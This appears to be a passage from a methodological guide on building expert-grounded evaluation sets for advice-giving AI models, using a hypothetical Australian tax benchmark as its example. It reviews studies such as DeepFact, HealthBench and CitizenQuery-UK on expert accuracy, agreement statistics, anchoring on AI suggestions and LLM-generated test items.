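When a direct answer to a patient's question would do harm, the clinicians in *MedRedFlag* corrected the question's premise instead. In one case, a smart ring had shown a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute, and the patient asked whether to request a chest examination. The clinician explained that the reading was very unlikely to be right, because the patient would have been unresponsive at that heart rate.

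To find such cases, the researchers had GPT-5 summarise the patient's question in one sentence, then summarise the question that the clinician's reply seemed to answer. If the two summaries differed substantially, the pair was flagged as a candidate. A physician checked 300 of the flagged pairs and found 7 that didn't belong. Among 60 unflagged pairs, the physician found one that GPT-5 had missed. At that rate, GPT-5 may have missed several hundred among the more than 30,000 unflagged pairs, though a single case is too few for a firm estimate.

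Another question shows how a simple reference answer can fail. A 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is red, and she asks how best to remove what she thinks is a splinter. Because of her diabetes, she needs to have the toe examined in an emergency department straight away. If the reference answer is only "go to the emergency department", a model can get full marks for saying so even if it also explains how to remove the splinter. But if the reference answer is a good guide to removing splinters, which is what she asked for, a model that sends her to the emergency department fails.

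The researchers therefore scored whether a reply corrected the false assumption separately from whether it went along with the assumption anyway. For the second check, physicians wrote a specific condition for each question, in this case whether the response describes splinter removal. GPT-5 warned the woman about infection and told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to approach it. A reply like this passes the first check but fails the second because it still describes splinter removal.

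### When the asker has left something out

A missing fact can also make a right response look wrong. Suppose a gardener writes that their tomato leaves are turning yellow. An expert asks how often they water, the gardener says twice a day, and the expert diagnoses overwatering. If an evaluator pairs the first message with the final diagnosis, a model that asks about watering scores zero, while a model that guesses "overwatering" gets full marks. Similarly, if the reference answer to the open tax question about the Brisbane flat is "20%", a model can score only by making up the asker's dates.

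Dongre and colleagues score whether a model asks or answers at the right time. They cut each of 6,306 dialogues at a point where the expert had to choose between the two, and test whether a model makes the same choice. GPT-4o did best, at 63%, or 65.5% when told to reason step by step. They also report that a simple rule gets 98.45% right if it can see the list of known and missing facts, but that list more or less determines the correct choice. A basic statistical classifier reached about 70% without the list and 89% with it, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in working out what is missing. The classifier was trained on examples, so it may have beaten GPT-4o partly by learning when these experts tend to ask.

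Even this scoring is too strict for some advice. A model might give the capital gains formula and say which dates to put into it, which is arguably more helpful than only asking for the dates or only giving an answer. The criteria for the open version therefore accept either the rule or a request for the dates.

### When a language model edits the expert's reply

Experts write forum replies in haste, and the replies are often terse. Many projects use a language model to tidy them up, which can make it hard to tell whether the knowledge in the reference answer came from the expert or the model.

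Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to add material to the questions from web pages the experts had linked to. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to rebuild the answers to identification questions, adding visual descriptions and chains of reasoning. They still describe the answers as expert-written, though this is only partly true of the rebuilt ones. When they tested 22 models in 2025, GPT-4.1 came first, identifying the right plant, pest or disease 43.9% of the time.

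This overlap of roles doesn't prove bias. GPT-4.1 may have been the best model, and three models from other developers did the grading. The identification score also looks fairly safe from bias, because it depends on a name, and rewriting an explanation doesn't necessarily change the name.

The reasoning score is more open to bias, because GPT-4.1-mini had written the kind of explanation that graders were looking for. It identified fewer things correctly than GPT-4o (34.6% against 39.3%) but scored higher for reasoning (2.75 out of 4 against 2.49). This could be because its responses shared a style with the reference explanations. However, GPT-4.1-mini also scored higher than GPT-4o on questions about managing plants and pests (0.75 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1), and it had not rebuilt the reference answers for those, so it may just write fuller explanations. Scoring the same responses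 against the experts' original replies would help to separate the two possibilities.

Gauba and colleagues gave the models less room to add things. A large Llama model from Meta extracted facts from each conversation, and GPT-4o turned those facts into questions. For multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o also wrote three wrong options, but the correct option was still the extracted fact. The weakness is that they dropped conversations in which the expert seemed unsure or referred the asker to a laboratory or a tree specialist. That makes grading easier, but sometimes the right advice is that nobody can identify the disease from a photo. The test would not penalize a model that always names a disease with confidence.

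For AskDocsAI, Huang and colleagues took 300 physicians' replies from r/AskDocs and told Llama 3.1 405B to lengthen them by explaining unclear terms and adding some sympathy, without changing any diagnosis or treatment. They wanted the longer replies for testing fact-checking methods, so they didn't need an answer key. They kept the physicians' replies and checked claims from the longer versions against them, which builders of answer keys should also do. A claim without support in the original may be a harmless explanation of a term, or it may be medical advice that no physician gave.

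The invented team should likewise keep the original reply beside the edited one, and record which model made the edits and when. Each criterion should point to a sentence in the original or to an official source. For the Brisbane flat, the record should show that the 20% comes from the worksheet, not from a forum reply. If a criterion has neither source, an expert should approve it or the team should delete it. The originals may contain personal data, so the team may have to store them privately and publish only the cleaned versions. The team can still rescore a model against the originals if anyone suspects that the editing gave that model an advantage.

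## Having experts answer the questions that certification leaves out

The invented team's 200 randomly drawn threads can fill the gaps in certification only if the experts answer them accurately. Recent evidence suggests that specialists working alone make many mistakes.

### Setting up the work

Experts shouldn't be allowed to drop threads they find awkward from the random sample, because the team would then end up with another collection of convenient questions. An expert who can't answer a thread from the facts given should say so and explain why, and the thread should stay in the set.

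A random sample of 200 questions will include very few on rare topics. If trusts come up in 2% of threads, the team can expect about four questions on them, too few to judge how well models handle them. The team can pay for 20 more, but it should tag them and leave them out of the overall average, because including them would give trusts about five times their real share.

Each question then needs an expert in the right specialty within the field. Someone who prepares wage earners' returns all year may never have applied the residency rules for capital gains. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied how well specialists check research reports written by AI. In a pilot, they found that people worked more slowly and made more errors when a report was even slightly outside their specialty. For example, a researcher who trained language models by reinforcement learning struggled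 with a report on models that retrieve documents. They also recruited current PhD students rather than professors, who had often lost touch with the details.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found no sign that physicians disagreed less when grading replies in their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. They also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a specialist might be right more often without agreeing more often.

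Two experts should answer each thread without seeing each other's work or the replies of the models under test. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), an expert revised 23 reference answers that GPT-4o had drafted. The expert saw only the instructions and the drafts, so they couldn't tailor a reference answer to the replies it would be used to judge.

Experts should also write down their reasons and sources, because a bare verdict is hard to check later. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem when their fact-checking program's verdicts differed from the labels in older test sets. One set, SciFact, listed as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The attached abstract reported no convincing link for common variants but discussed a rare variant that may raise the risk, so a reader could see that the claim was too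 broad. Another set, ExpertQA, included no such evidence. Specialists who reviewed 30 disputed labels there agreed with the program on 28, but many disputes in that set remained hard to settle.

If two experts each answered 200 threads at the pace of the clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues, they would need about 118 hours in total, not including time to discuss disagreements.

### How often specialists are right

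The main experiment in *DeepFact* measured expert accuracy unusually directly. Each specialist was a PhD student with at least one first-author paper in their field, such as public health or control theory. They wrote six research questions in their own area, and AI systems wrote reports answering these questions. The specialist then picked the three reports they felt surest about and judged 40 claims in each against the published literature. They earned about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test.

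The hidden test consisted of check items mixed in with the ordinary claims. The researchers made most of the check items by planting an error in a real sentence from a report, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualifier so that a narrow result became a general one. They based these errors on mistakes they had seen AI systems make. This method takes little work, because the person making the item only has to confirm that the change introduced an error.

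For the supported items, the researchers chose narrow claims with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source backed each claim. The researchers planned one supported item for every four unsupported ones, and the final test set had 23 supported and 120 unsupported items. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the specialists how they had made each item, and the specialists accepted 99.3% of the intended answers.

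Working alone, the specialists in *DeepFact* got 60.8% of the check items right. Three rounds of auditing followed, with a stronger AI agent each time. Wherever the agent disagreed with the current answer, it submitted a verdict and evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the answer. Accuracy rose to about 80%, then 86%, and finally 90.9%. The later rounds were also quicker, since the unaided round took almost two-thirds of the specialists' time on the test set.

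The specialists scored 60.8%, but they would have scored 84% by answering "unsupported" every time. Only 23 items were supported, so at least 33 of their 56 mistakes came from accepting a claim with a planted error.

This imbalance also makes the improvement harder to interpret. A specialist who only became more suspicious would have scored higher on this test, even while rejecting more true claims. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, so a specialist who distrusted every claim would have done badly on the ordinary ones. Separate scores for supported and unsupported claims would help show whether specialists became better judges or only more suspicious.

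Specialists seem to have used some judgement in responding to the agents, according to a breakdown whose totals match the first audit round. They switched on 32 of the 40 items where they were wrong and the agent was right, and held firm on 19 of the 23 where they were right and the agent was wrong. Specialist and agent together did better than either alone, and the agent by itself was right on about 73% of items. But both were wrong on another 16 items, which all stayed wrong. The procedure can hardly fix such errors, because it sends only disagreements to audit.

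The four cases in which an agent talked a specialist out of a right answer show that persuasion is a risk. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. A stronger model may also argue more convincingly for a wrong answer.

Repeated exposure could also explain part of the gain. Specialists saw some claims several times and became more familiar with the reports, and no comparison group spent the same extra time without an agent. The sample was also small, since 15 reports at three per specialist implies only five specialists. Checking a sentence against the scientific literature is also different from advising a taxpayer, who needs someone to find the rule and apply it to their facts. The 60.8% is therefore a good reason to measure tax experts' accuracy, but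 a poor estimate of it.

The finished benchmark is also somewhat circular. The researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, supplied the challenges in the last two audit rounds. It then scored 83.4% on the resulting labels, against 69.1% for the best rival running on the same model. DeepFact-Eval may well be the better fact-checker, but its challenges had helped to shape the labels used to score it.

The invented team can make hidden check items from its certified threads. It removes the official replies, changes the names and amounts so a search won't find the thread, reworks the answers, and mixes 40 of these questions into the experts' 200. Forty questions are enough to tell whether the experts are right about 60% or 90% of the time, but not to rank individual experts. Certified questions are probably easier than uncertified ones, so the experts' true accuracy on the 200 may be somewhat lower.

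### What agreement between experts measures

Most projects report how often their experts agree, which is much easier to measure than how often they are right. Suppose two experts grade the same 200 answers:

| | Expert B: correct | Expert B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: correct | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| Expert A: incorrect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But each of them marks 82.5% of answers correct, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

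κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example pₑ = 0.825² + 0.175² ≈ 0.711, so κ = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the experts. If the two experts had still disagreed 15 times each way but had marked half of the answers incorrect, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Comparing kappas from different test sets is therefore risky.

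Values near 0.48 are common. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians which of two AI replies to a medical question was better. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions, and kappa was 0.47. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.43.

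Neither percentage agreement nor kappa can reveal an error that both experts share, because they compare the experts' marks with each other, not with the true answer. Suppose both experts have forgotten the residency rule, and 12 of the 150 answers they both marked correct wrongly allow a former foreign resident the full 50% capital gains discount. Agreement is still 85% and kappa is still 0.48. If expert B remembered the rule and marked those 12 answers incorrect, agreement would fall to 79% and kappa to about 0.36. The team might conclude that its grading had got worse, even though expert B had caught a serious error.

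Anything that pushes experts in the same direction, such as a shared textbook or employer, can raise agreement. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that second annotators working slightly outside their field often deferred to the first. To catch an error that both annotators make, the team needs outside evidence, such as the text of the law or a hidden check item on that point.

### Settling disagreements

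The accountant and the tax preparer who answered the 130 exam questions for Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues were both authors of the study. As is common, they worked separately and then met to resolve their differences. Two disagreements remained, so the team consulted someone from a non-profit organisation, who agreed with the accountant on both.

This is a reasonable way to label exam questions with definite answers. However, if the experts went through every question in the three-hour meeting, they had less than a minute and a half for each. The researchers also don't report how many answers differed before the meeting, which would have shown how hard the questions were. They describe the last step both as a majority vote and as finding a consultant who could confirm the accountant's answers. Asking for confirmation is a weaker check than giving the question to someone who has seen neither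 answer.

A third expert can break a tie, but the answer remains uncertain. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicator's verdict is one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided the other way. They model an expert's verdict as a biased coin toss. If three out of five experts favour an answer, another expert with similar training should match it about 60% of the time. Over 100 such questions, that expert has about a one-in-60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the test barely separates experts from guessers.

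They found the same pattern in chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference answers for 500 images, and three others served as a human comparison. The task included spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Where all five radiologists agreed, the other three were right 98% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were each right 72% of the time. Where the five split three to two, the other three scored 67% and the models 62% and 60%. Averaging the contested and clear images together therefore made the models look closer to the radiologists than they were.

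Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of items in each. The numbers matter because some groups are tiny. For enlarged hearts, only about six of the 162 unanimous images were positive. Two opinions per question give only a rough idea of how contested it is, so the invented team could send some of its disputed questions to several more experts.

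In their model, the correct answer is whatever most experts would say. That makes sense for a doubtful shadow on an X-ray, but often not for tax questions, where one expert who cites the current section of the law should outweigh two who remember the old one.

Before anyone votes, the team should find out why the experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician judgements from HealthBench. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high for questions that lacked context or were ambiguous as for questions with no uncertainty. They were no higher when medicine itself had no clear answer. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient graders cut the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so such graders were not the main cause. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would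 prevent only some of it.

If a fact is missing, the reference answer should be conditional, like the one for the open version of the Brisbane question. If an expert has overlooked a rule, the answer should follow the source. Where the law or the evidence leaves room for choice, the item should list every answer a competent expert could defend, and a model should get credit for any of them. For instance, one physician might send a patient with a sore back to physiotherapy now and another might wait two weeks. Both plans are sound, but a majority vote would penalise a model for giving the minority answer.

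Keeping several answers can also let the team avoid arguing about which one is wrong, so each accepted answer should have its own source or written justification. If a question needs a single answer and no source settles it, the team can use a majority vote. It should record the count, because two votes to one is much weaker evidence than three to none.

### Marking replies directly

Experts can also mark each model's replies. Allens (2025), an Australian law firm, did this with 30 questions from ten areas of law, including tax. It put each question to seven AI systems three times, for 630 replies in total. A panel of 23 senior lawyers gave each reply up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. They judged the replies by the standard of a lawyer five years after admission, and a central team moderated the marks from different practice groups.

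Separate marks reveal problems that a single verdict would hide. A reply can state the law correctly and still cite a case that doesn't exist. For citations, a reply earned no marks if the case didn't exist and one mark if the citation was incorrect. The lawyers also noticed foreign law mixed into Australian answers, which a grader without local knowledge might miss.

When lawyers mark replies directly, they have to do it again for every new model. Allens left out several models that came out during its testing because it had no time to mark them. A written reference answer takes more work at first, but evaluators can reuse it. The same lawyers wrote the questions and assessed the replies, so a misunderstanding of the law could affect both. Allens chose not to have human lawyers sit the test, so readers can use its marks to compare the systems with one another but not with practising lawyers.

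### Letting experts edit a model's draft

Writing answers from scratch is slow, so experts can instead correct drafts written by a language model. Lyu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to draft grading criteria for 7,034 medical questions. One physician suggested changes to each draft, a second reviewed them, and both had to agree before the criteria were final. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost about $15,000.

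That is 5.4 minutes per question, compared with 17.7 minutes for clinicians who wrote criteria themselves in the study by Shah and colleagues. The tasks differ, but the saving looks large, perhaps too large. If the total includes the three physicians' votes on which reply was better, as the paper implies, each vote or review took little more than a minute on average. Three-quarters of the drafts passed in the first loop of revision, which may mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians accepted them too readily.

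Lyu and colleagues also compared the automatic drafts with the physicians' revisions by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each. Its overall HealthBench score rose from 40.6 to 46.9 with the drafts and to 51.0 with the revised criteria. On a test of medical reasoning, the revised criteria raised its score from 39.2 to 46.1, while the drafts did not improve it. But the model trained on the drafts scored higher on safety and ethics, with 85.3 against 81.7.

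These results measure how useful the criteria were for training, not how accurate they were. A model trained on flawed criteria can still learn good behavior, such as telling people when to seek urgent care. The physicians' edits probably helped, but the comparison doesn't show how many draft criteria were wrong or how many errors the physicians missed.

The main danger is anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers who labelled quotes from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster. On the main set of quotes, they averaged between 66 and 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for unaided workers, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

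Seeing GPT-4's suggestions greatly changed the labels workers chose. Without the suggestions on screen, the majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. With them, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, even when workers were told on screen that the suggestions came from AI. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, the share on which all five workers agreed rose from 8% to 38%, which would normally be taken as a sign of better labelling.

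Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unwarranted labels. The same model scored 0.47 against the labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against those from workers who had seen its suggestions. These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, so tax experts checking a calculation might be harder to sway.

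Expertise seems to give only partial protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work.

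However, in the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers found no detectable difference between physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and so no sign that the physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. But these physicians were making decisions about patients, whereas an expert paid to edit drafts has the model's wording on the page from the start.

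Warnings may reduce anchoring. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, half of the AI recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations. However, the ratings came from three other language models. Using such ratings to build a test set would create another way for errors that models share to enter the reference answers.

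A safer approach is to have experts commit to an answer before they see any AI output, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did. For each of the 200 threads, the invented team's experts first write a short answer with its source. A model then submits objections with evidence, and the experts decide whether to change anything. This takes longer than editing a draft, but the team keeps a version of every answer written without AI help.

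The invented team should also record who wrote what, as it does for edited forum replies. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, reports that people made 65.5% of the revisions to its reference answers but only 18.7% of those to its questions. When the team rescores the tested models against the revised answers, most models' scores may rise if those answers are more accurate. If the model that raised the objections gains far more than the others, the experts may have deferred to it too often.

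## Generating further cases with a language model

The certified and expert sets give the hypothetical team 600 items, and it can't afford more expert answers, so it has a language model generate another 2,000 cases. How far the team can trust a generated case depends mainly on how much of the reference answer came from the model. The cases range from those where the model only rephrases a question that an official has already answered to those where it makes up both the taxpayer and the advice.

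| Method | What the generator writes | Where the answer comes from | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reword a certified question | New wording | The certified reply | The new wording changes the facts |
| 2. Change a fact | The question with the new fact in it | A rule that a program applies | The new fact falls outside the rule |
| 3. Write from an official text | Question and answer | The text, as the generator reads it | The answer loses a condition |
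| 4. Write a question for experts | The question | Experts | Some subjects never come up |
| 5. Invent both | Question and answer | Whatever the generator learned in training | Any mistake the generator has learned |

The safest methods add the least coverage. If the team reworded each of its 400 certified items five times, it would have 2,000 new cases that still covered only the questions moderators had chosen to certify. A generator working from the whole ATO website could cover every subject on it, but nobody at the ATO would have checked the answers.

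### Rewording a certified question

An invented rewording of the Brisbane question might be: "Bought a unit in Brissie to rent out when I was living in London. I'm in Oz for good now and a tax resident. Do I get half off the CGT when I sell?" The reference answer to the open version still applies because the facts are the same.

Small changes in the generated case can mean the old answer no longer fits the question. If the generator writes "a home in Brisbane" instead of a flat bought as an investment, the exemption for a person's main home may apply. If it writes "permanent resident", it replaces a tax status with an immigration status.

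Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) guarded against this in *KrishokChat*, a test of farming advice in Bengali, by keeping chemical names, doses, units and numbers exactly the same across the six dialects of their questions. The invented team could do the same with its dates, amounts and legal terms, and use software to confirm that each one is unchanged. This check would miss an added word such as "home", so someone still has to read the rewordings.

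### Changing a fact and recalculating

Suppose the owner of the Brisbane flat had become an Australian tax resident on 25 November 2018 instead of 9 March 2022. They would have been a resident for 2,400 of the 3,000 days they owned it, so the formula would give a discount of 2,400 ÷ (2 × 3,000) = 40%, leaving $120,000 of the $200,000 gain taxable. A short program can produce hundreds of cases like this with correct answers, and the language model only has to write the new date into the question.

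A change can take a case outside the formula's scope while the formula still returns a believable number. Suppose the program moves the purchase to 1 September 2024. The owner then holds the flat for 293 days, all of them as a resident, and the formula gives 50%. The correct discount is zero, because they owned the flat for less than a year. If the program moves the purchase to 2009, the formula doesn't apply, because it covers only assets bought after 8 May 2012, and the answer may depend on the flat's value on that date.

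An expert should therefore write limits into the program: a purchase after 8 May 2012, at least a year of ownership, a sale before July 2027, an individual owner who has never lived in the flat, and no time as a temporary resident. The program should send any case outside these limits back to an expert instead of calculating an answer. Some of those cases will be worth the expert's time, because a good test set should catch a model that applies the formula outside its limits. Such a model would advise the owner who held the flat for 293 days to claim half.

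The method works only where the answer follows from a rule. A program can recalculate a discount, but it can't work out how advice about a sore back should change when the patient is 70 instead of 30.

### Writing questions and answers from an official text

CitizenQuery-UK, which Majithia and colleagues published in February 2026, is the main example of this method. They gave Qwen 2.5 72B the text of each of the 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, along with a list of instructions and four sample questions modelled on posts from online forums, mostly Reddit. For each page, the model made up a persona, wrote a question such a person might ask, and answered it using only that page.

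They describe the output as nine pairs per page, which would make about 25,000 pairs, and 22,066 remained after they removed faulty output. However, their published prompt asks for four pairs at a time, and they ran the task three times per page, which would make twelve pairs per page. The published prompt may therefore not be exactly the one that produced the dataset.

The three reviewers went through their 100 pairs twice. The team also changed the prompt after comments from an outside reviewer and early test results, partly to stop the generator from needlessly referring people to other authorities. Majithia and colleagues don't report how many errors the reviewers found. Even if they found none, a sample of 100 could not rule out an error rate of about 3%, or roughly 650 wrong answers in the full set.

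The scoring compares a tested model's claims with the generated answer and never with the gov.uk page, so Majithia and colleagues have to make the strong assumption that each answer is "a perfect semantic representation" of the official text. They argue that this should hold because the generator worked only from that text. Their practical reason for leaving the pages out of the grading is that government pages contain many conditions for different readers, such as people under 18 or people who aren't British citizens, and a grader would have to be a capable model to tell which ones apply to the asker.

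That description is fair, but the same difficulty applied when the generator wrote the reference answers. If the generator chose the wrong condition, every model that chose the right one loses points.

One of the three sample rows printed with the dataset shows how generation can go wrong. An employer who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund asks how to get help from HMRC. The reference answer says the money usually comes within three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer provides bank details. Ten days is less than three weeks, so the generator has probably mixed up processing times for two different circumstances. The row also gives the employer an implausible persona, a girl under 18.

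Reza and colleagues provide better evidence on the assumption. They gave six models questions about treating crops, along with the exact passage from a government manual that contained the answer. Even with the passage, between 4% and 7% of the replies included chemical details that the source did not support. If Qwen made mistakes as often, roughly 900 to 1,500 of the CitizenQuery-UK answers would contain unsupported details. Its error rate could well be lower, since plain English guidance is easier to summarise than pesticide doses in Bengali.

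Hu and colleagues put more human work into TaxPraBen, their Chinese tax benchmark. ChatGPT used official tax documents to write the questions and answers for 900 of the benchmark's roughly 7,300 items. After each round, people reviewed the pairs and adjusted the prompts, and experts corrected wrong facts or added missing ones. In one case, ChatGPT asked for the consumption tax rate on passenger cars and gave the answer as 3%. That rate applies only to cars with engines over 1.0 and up to 1.5 litres, so a reviewer added the engine size to the question.

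The repaired question has one right answer, but it no longer sounds much like something a car buyer would ask. The reviewer could instead have kept the vague question and made the answer conditional, as in the open version of the Brisbane item. That would have tested whether a model's answer takes into account that the rate depends on the engine.

Reza and colleagues divided 284 government publications into 2,946 passages and copied the factual answers from them word for word, so the generator varied only the questions. This prevents the generator from inventing doses in the answer key. However, a passage may not answer its question, and a short, correct reply may not resemble the long reference answer. Expert checking was also limited. The researchers checked the 85,979 generated items mainly with automated methods. Most of the human review covered a separate set of 1,000 real questions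 from farmers, and an agricultural extension officer reviewed only 69 of those.

### Having experts answer generated questions

In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test, physicians needed 8 to 16 hours to write each case with its criteria, and independent review took another 2 to 4 hours (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Having a model write the questions could save some of this time, leaving the experts to write the answers.

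HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test built this way. Zheng and colleagues report that a language model produced most of its 5,000 conversations. Others came from people trying to make models fail, and some started from search queries. OpenAI said it selected the conversations for difficulty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

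The physicians' grading criteria, a median of 11 per conversation, are each worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* in which a clinician's haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and getting worse despite treatment. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. The assistant made by the researchers' own company mentioned fluids but not emergency help and gave no specific dose, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25. HealthBench counts negative totals as zero.

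Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, each case being one reply judged on one criterion. Disagreement was most common, at 30%, on whether a reply had sought enough context, and least common, at 19%, on whether it had expressed uncertainty properly. OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. All of these judgements concern 34 criteria that many conversations share, so they can't be used to estimate how much physicians would agree on the tens of thousands of other criteria, each written for a single conversation.

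Having physicians write the criteria keeps the generator's medical errors out of the answer key, but doesn't affect which questions it generates. Suppose a generator has wrongly learned that anyone who is a resident when they sell gets the full capital gains discount. It will then treat past residency as irrelevant and seldom produce a case about someone who moved to Australia partway through owning a flat. Even if experts answered all the other questions perfectly, the test set would still miss an expensive mistake, and a tested model with the same gap would score too high.

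Selecting hard questions can also bias a test. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their cases, but then removed those on which DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored above 50%. This made the test harder, but it also selected for the weaknesses of those three models. A model from another company may look better by comparison simply because the cases weren't chosen for its weaknesses.

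HealthBench Professional (2026), OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, uses real conversations. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI selected the test's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models. The cases are not a typical sample of clinicians' questions. About a third came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *InclusionMed* (2026) reported scores on the test in November 2026, adjusted for the length of the reply.

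Physicians who wrote replies for HealthBench Professional scored only 43.7 out of 100, even with unlimited time and web access, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. When physicians answered 285 of Zheng and colleagues' cases, they met only 34% of the criteria. Experts asked to list everything a good answer might contain probably list more than a competent colleague would write, so a low score against such a list doesn't show that the advice was bad.

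The invented team has little reason to pay experts to answer generated questions, because it already has 3,000 real threads without answers. The exception is a subject that nobody has posted about yet. For example, few people will ask how the July 2027 capital gains rules affect a sale until they have sold something, and the team would want its test items ready by then.

### Inventing both question and answer

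Without a source or an expert, a language model might produce this invented item. An engineer bought a flat in Perth while working in Singapore, became an Australian resident four years later, and sold the flat four years after that for a gain of $150,000. The reference answer is: "As you were a resident when you sold and had owned the property for more than 12 months, you are entitled to the full 50% discount, so $75,000 is taxable."

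The official ATO account made the same mistake. The engineer was a resident for half the time, so the discount is about 25% and about $112,500 is taxable. The wrong answer is clear and confident and includes a figure, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to question it.

How often this happens depends on the generator and the field. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 115 questions from German university tax exams. Qwen 2.5 72B, the model that wrote CitizenQuery-UK, earned 19% of the points, and the best model earned 39%. Newer models would surely do better, and an exam in German tax law is harder than most questions from the public. The comparison is also unfair to CitizenQuery-UK, where the model had the official page to work from. Still, the 19% score is a good reason not to let a model like this write tax answers from memory.

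In the crop treatment test by Reza and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 26B matched the manual's chemicals and doses exactly on 39% of questions from memory and on 54% when given the passage. Exact matching is strict, so both figures understate how much useful advice the model gave. Providing the passage helped a lot, but many answers would still need checking.

Invented pairs are fine for trying out the grading software before the real items are ready. If a question turns out to be good, the team can keep it, throw away the invented answer and send the question to an expert.

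### Steering the generator with a coverage grid

Unless developers control the mix of subjects, a language model will write about whatever its prompt or source makes prominent. CitizenQuery-UK has about nine questions per page, so its mix of subjects depends on how gov.uk divides its content into pages. A page that helps a few hundred people a year gets about as many questions as one that helps millions. This is reasonable for finding the parts of gov.uk on which models answer poorly, but the average score doesn't estimate how often the public would get good answers.

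The invented team can do better because it has real questions to copy the mix from. It sorts its 3,000 unanswered threads into a coverage grid, a table that counts real questions by subject and by the kind of difficulty they present. These counts are invented:

| Subject | All facts given | Decisive fact missing | Asker has the wrong idea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work deductions | 420 | 360 | 120 | 900 |
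| Capital gains | 150 | 330 | 120 | 600 |
| Residency and foreign income | 90 | 240 | 120 | 450 |
| Everything else | 510 | 390 | 150 | 1,050 |
| Total | 1,170 | 1,320 | 510 | 3,000 |

The 2,000 generated cases should follow these proportions, so 220 should be capital gains questions with a decisive fact missing. A language model can do the sorting if a person checks a sample. Its sorting errors would distort the proportions a little but wouldn't put wrong answers into the key.

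The grid also shows where each method can help. Suppose the team makes 600 cases by rewording certified questions, 600 by changing facts and 800 from official texts. The rewordings will only add to cells that the certified set already covers, and the cases from official texts will have to fill most of the gaps. The team should label each case with its method so that it can later check whether one method produces more errors than the others.

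### Removing near-duplicates

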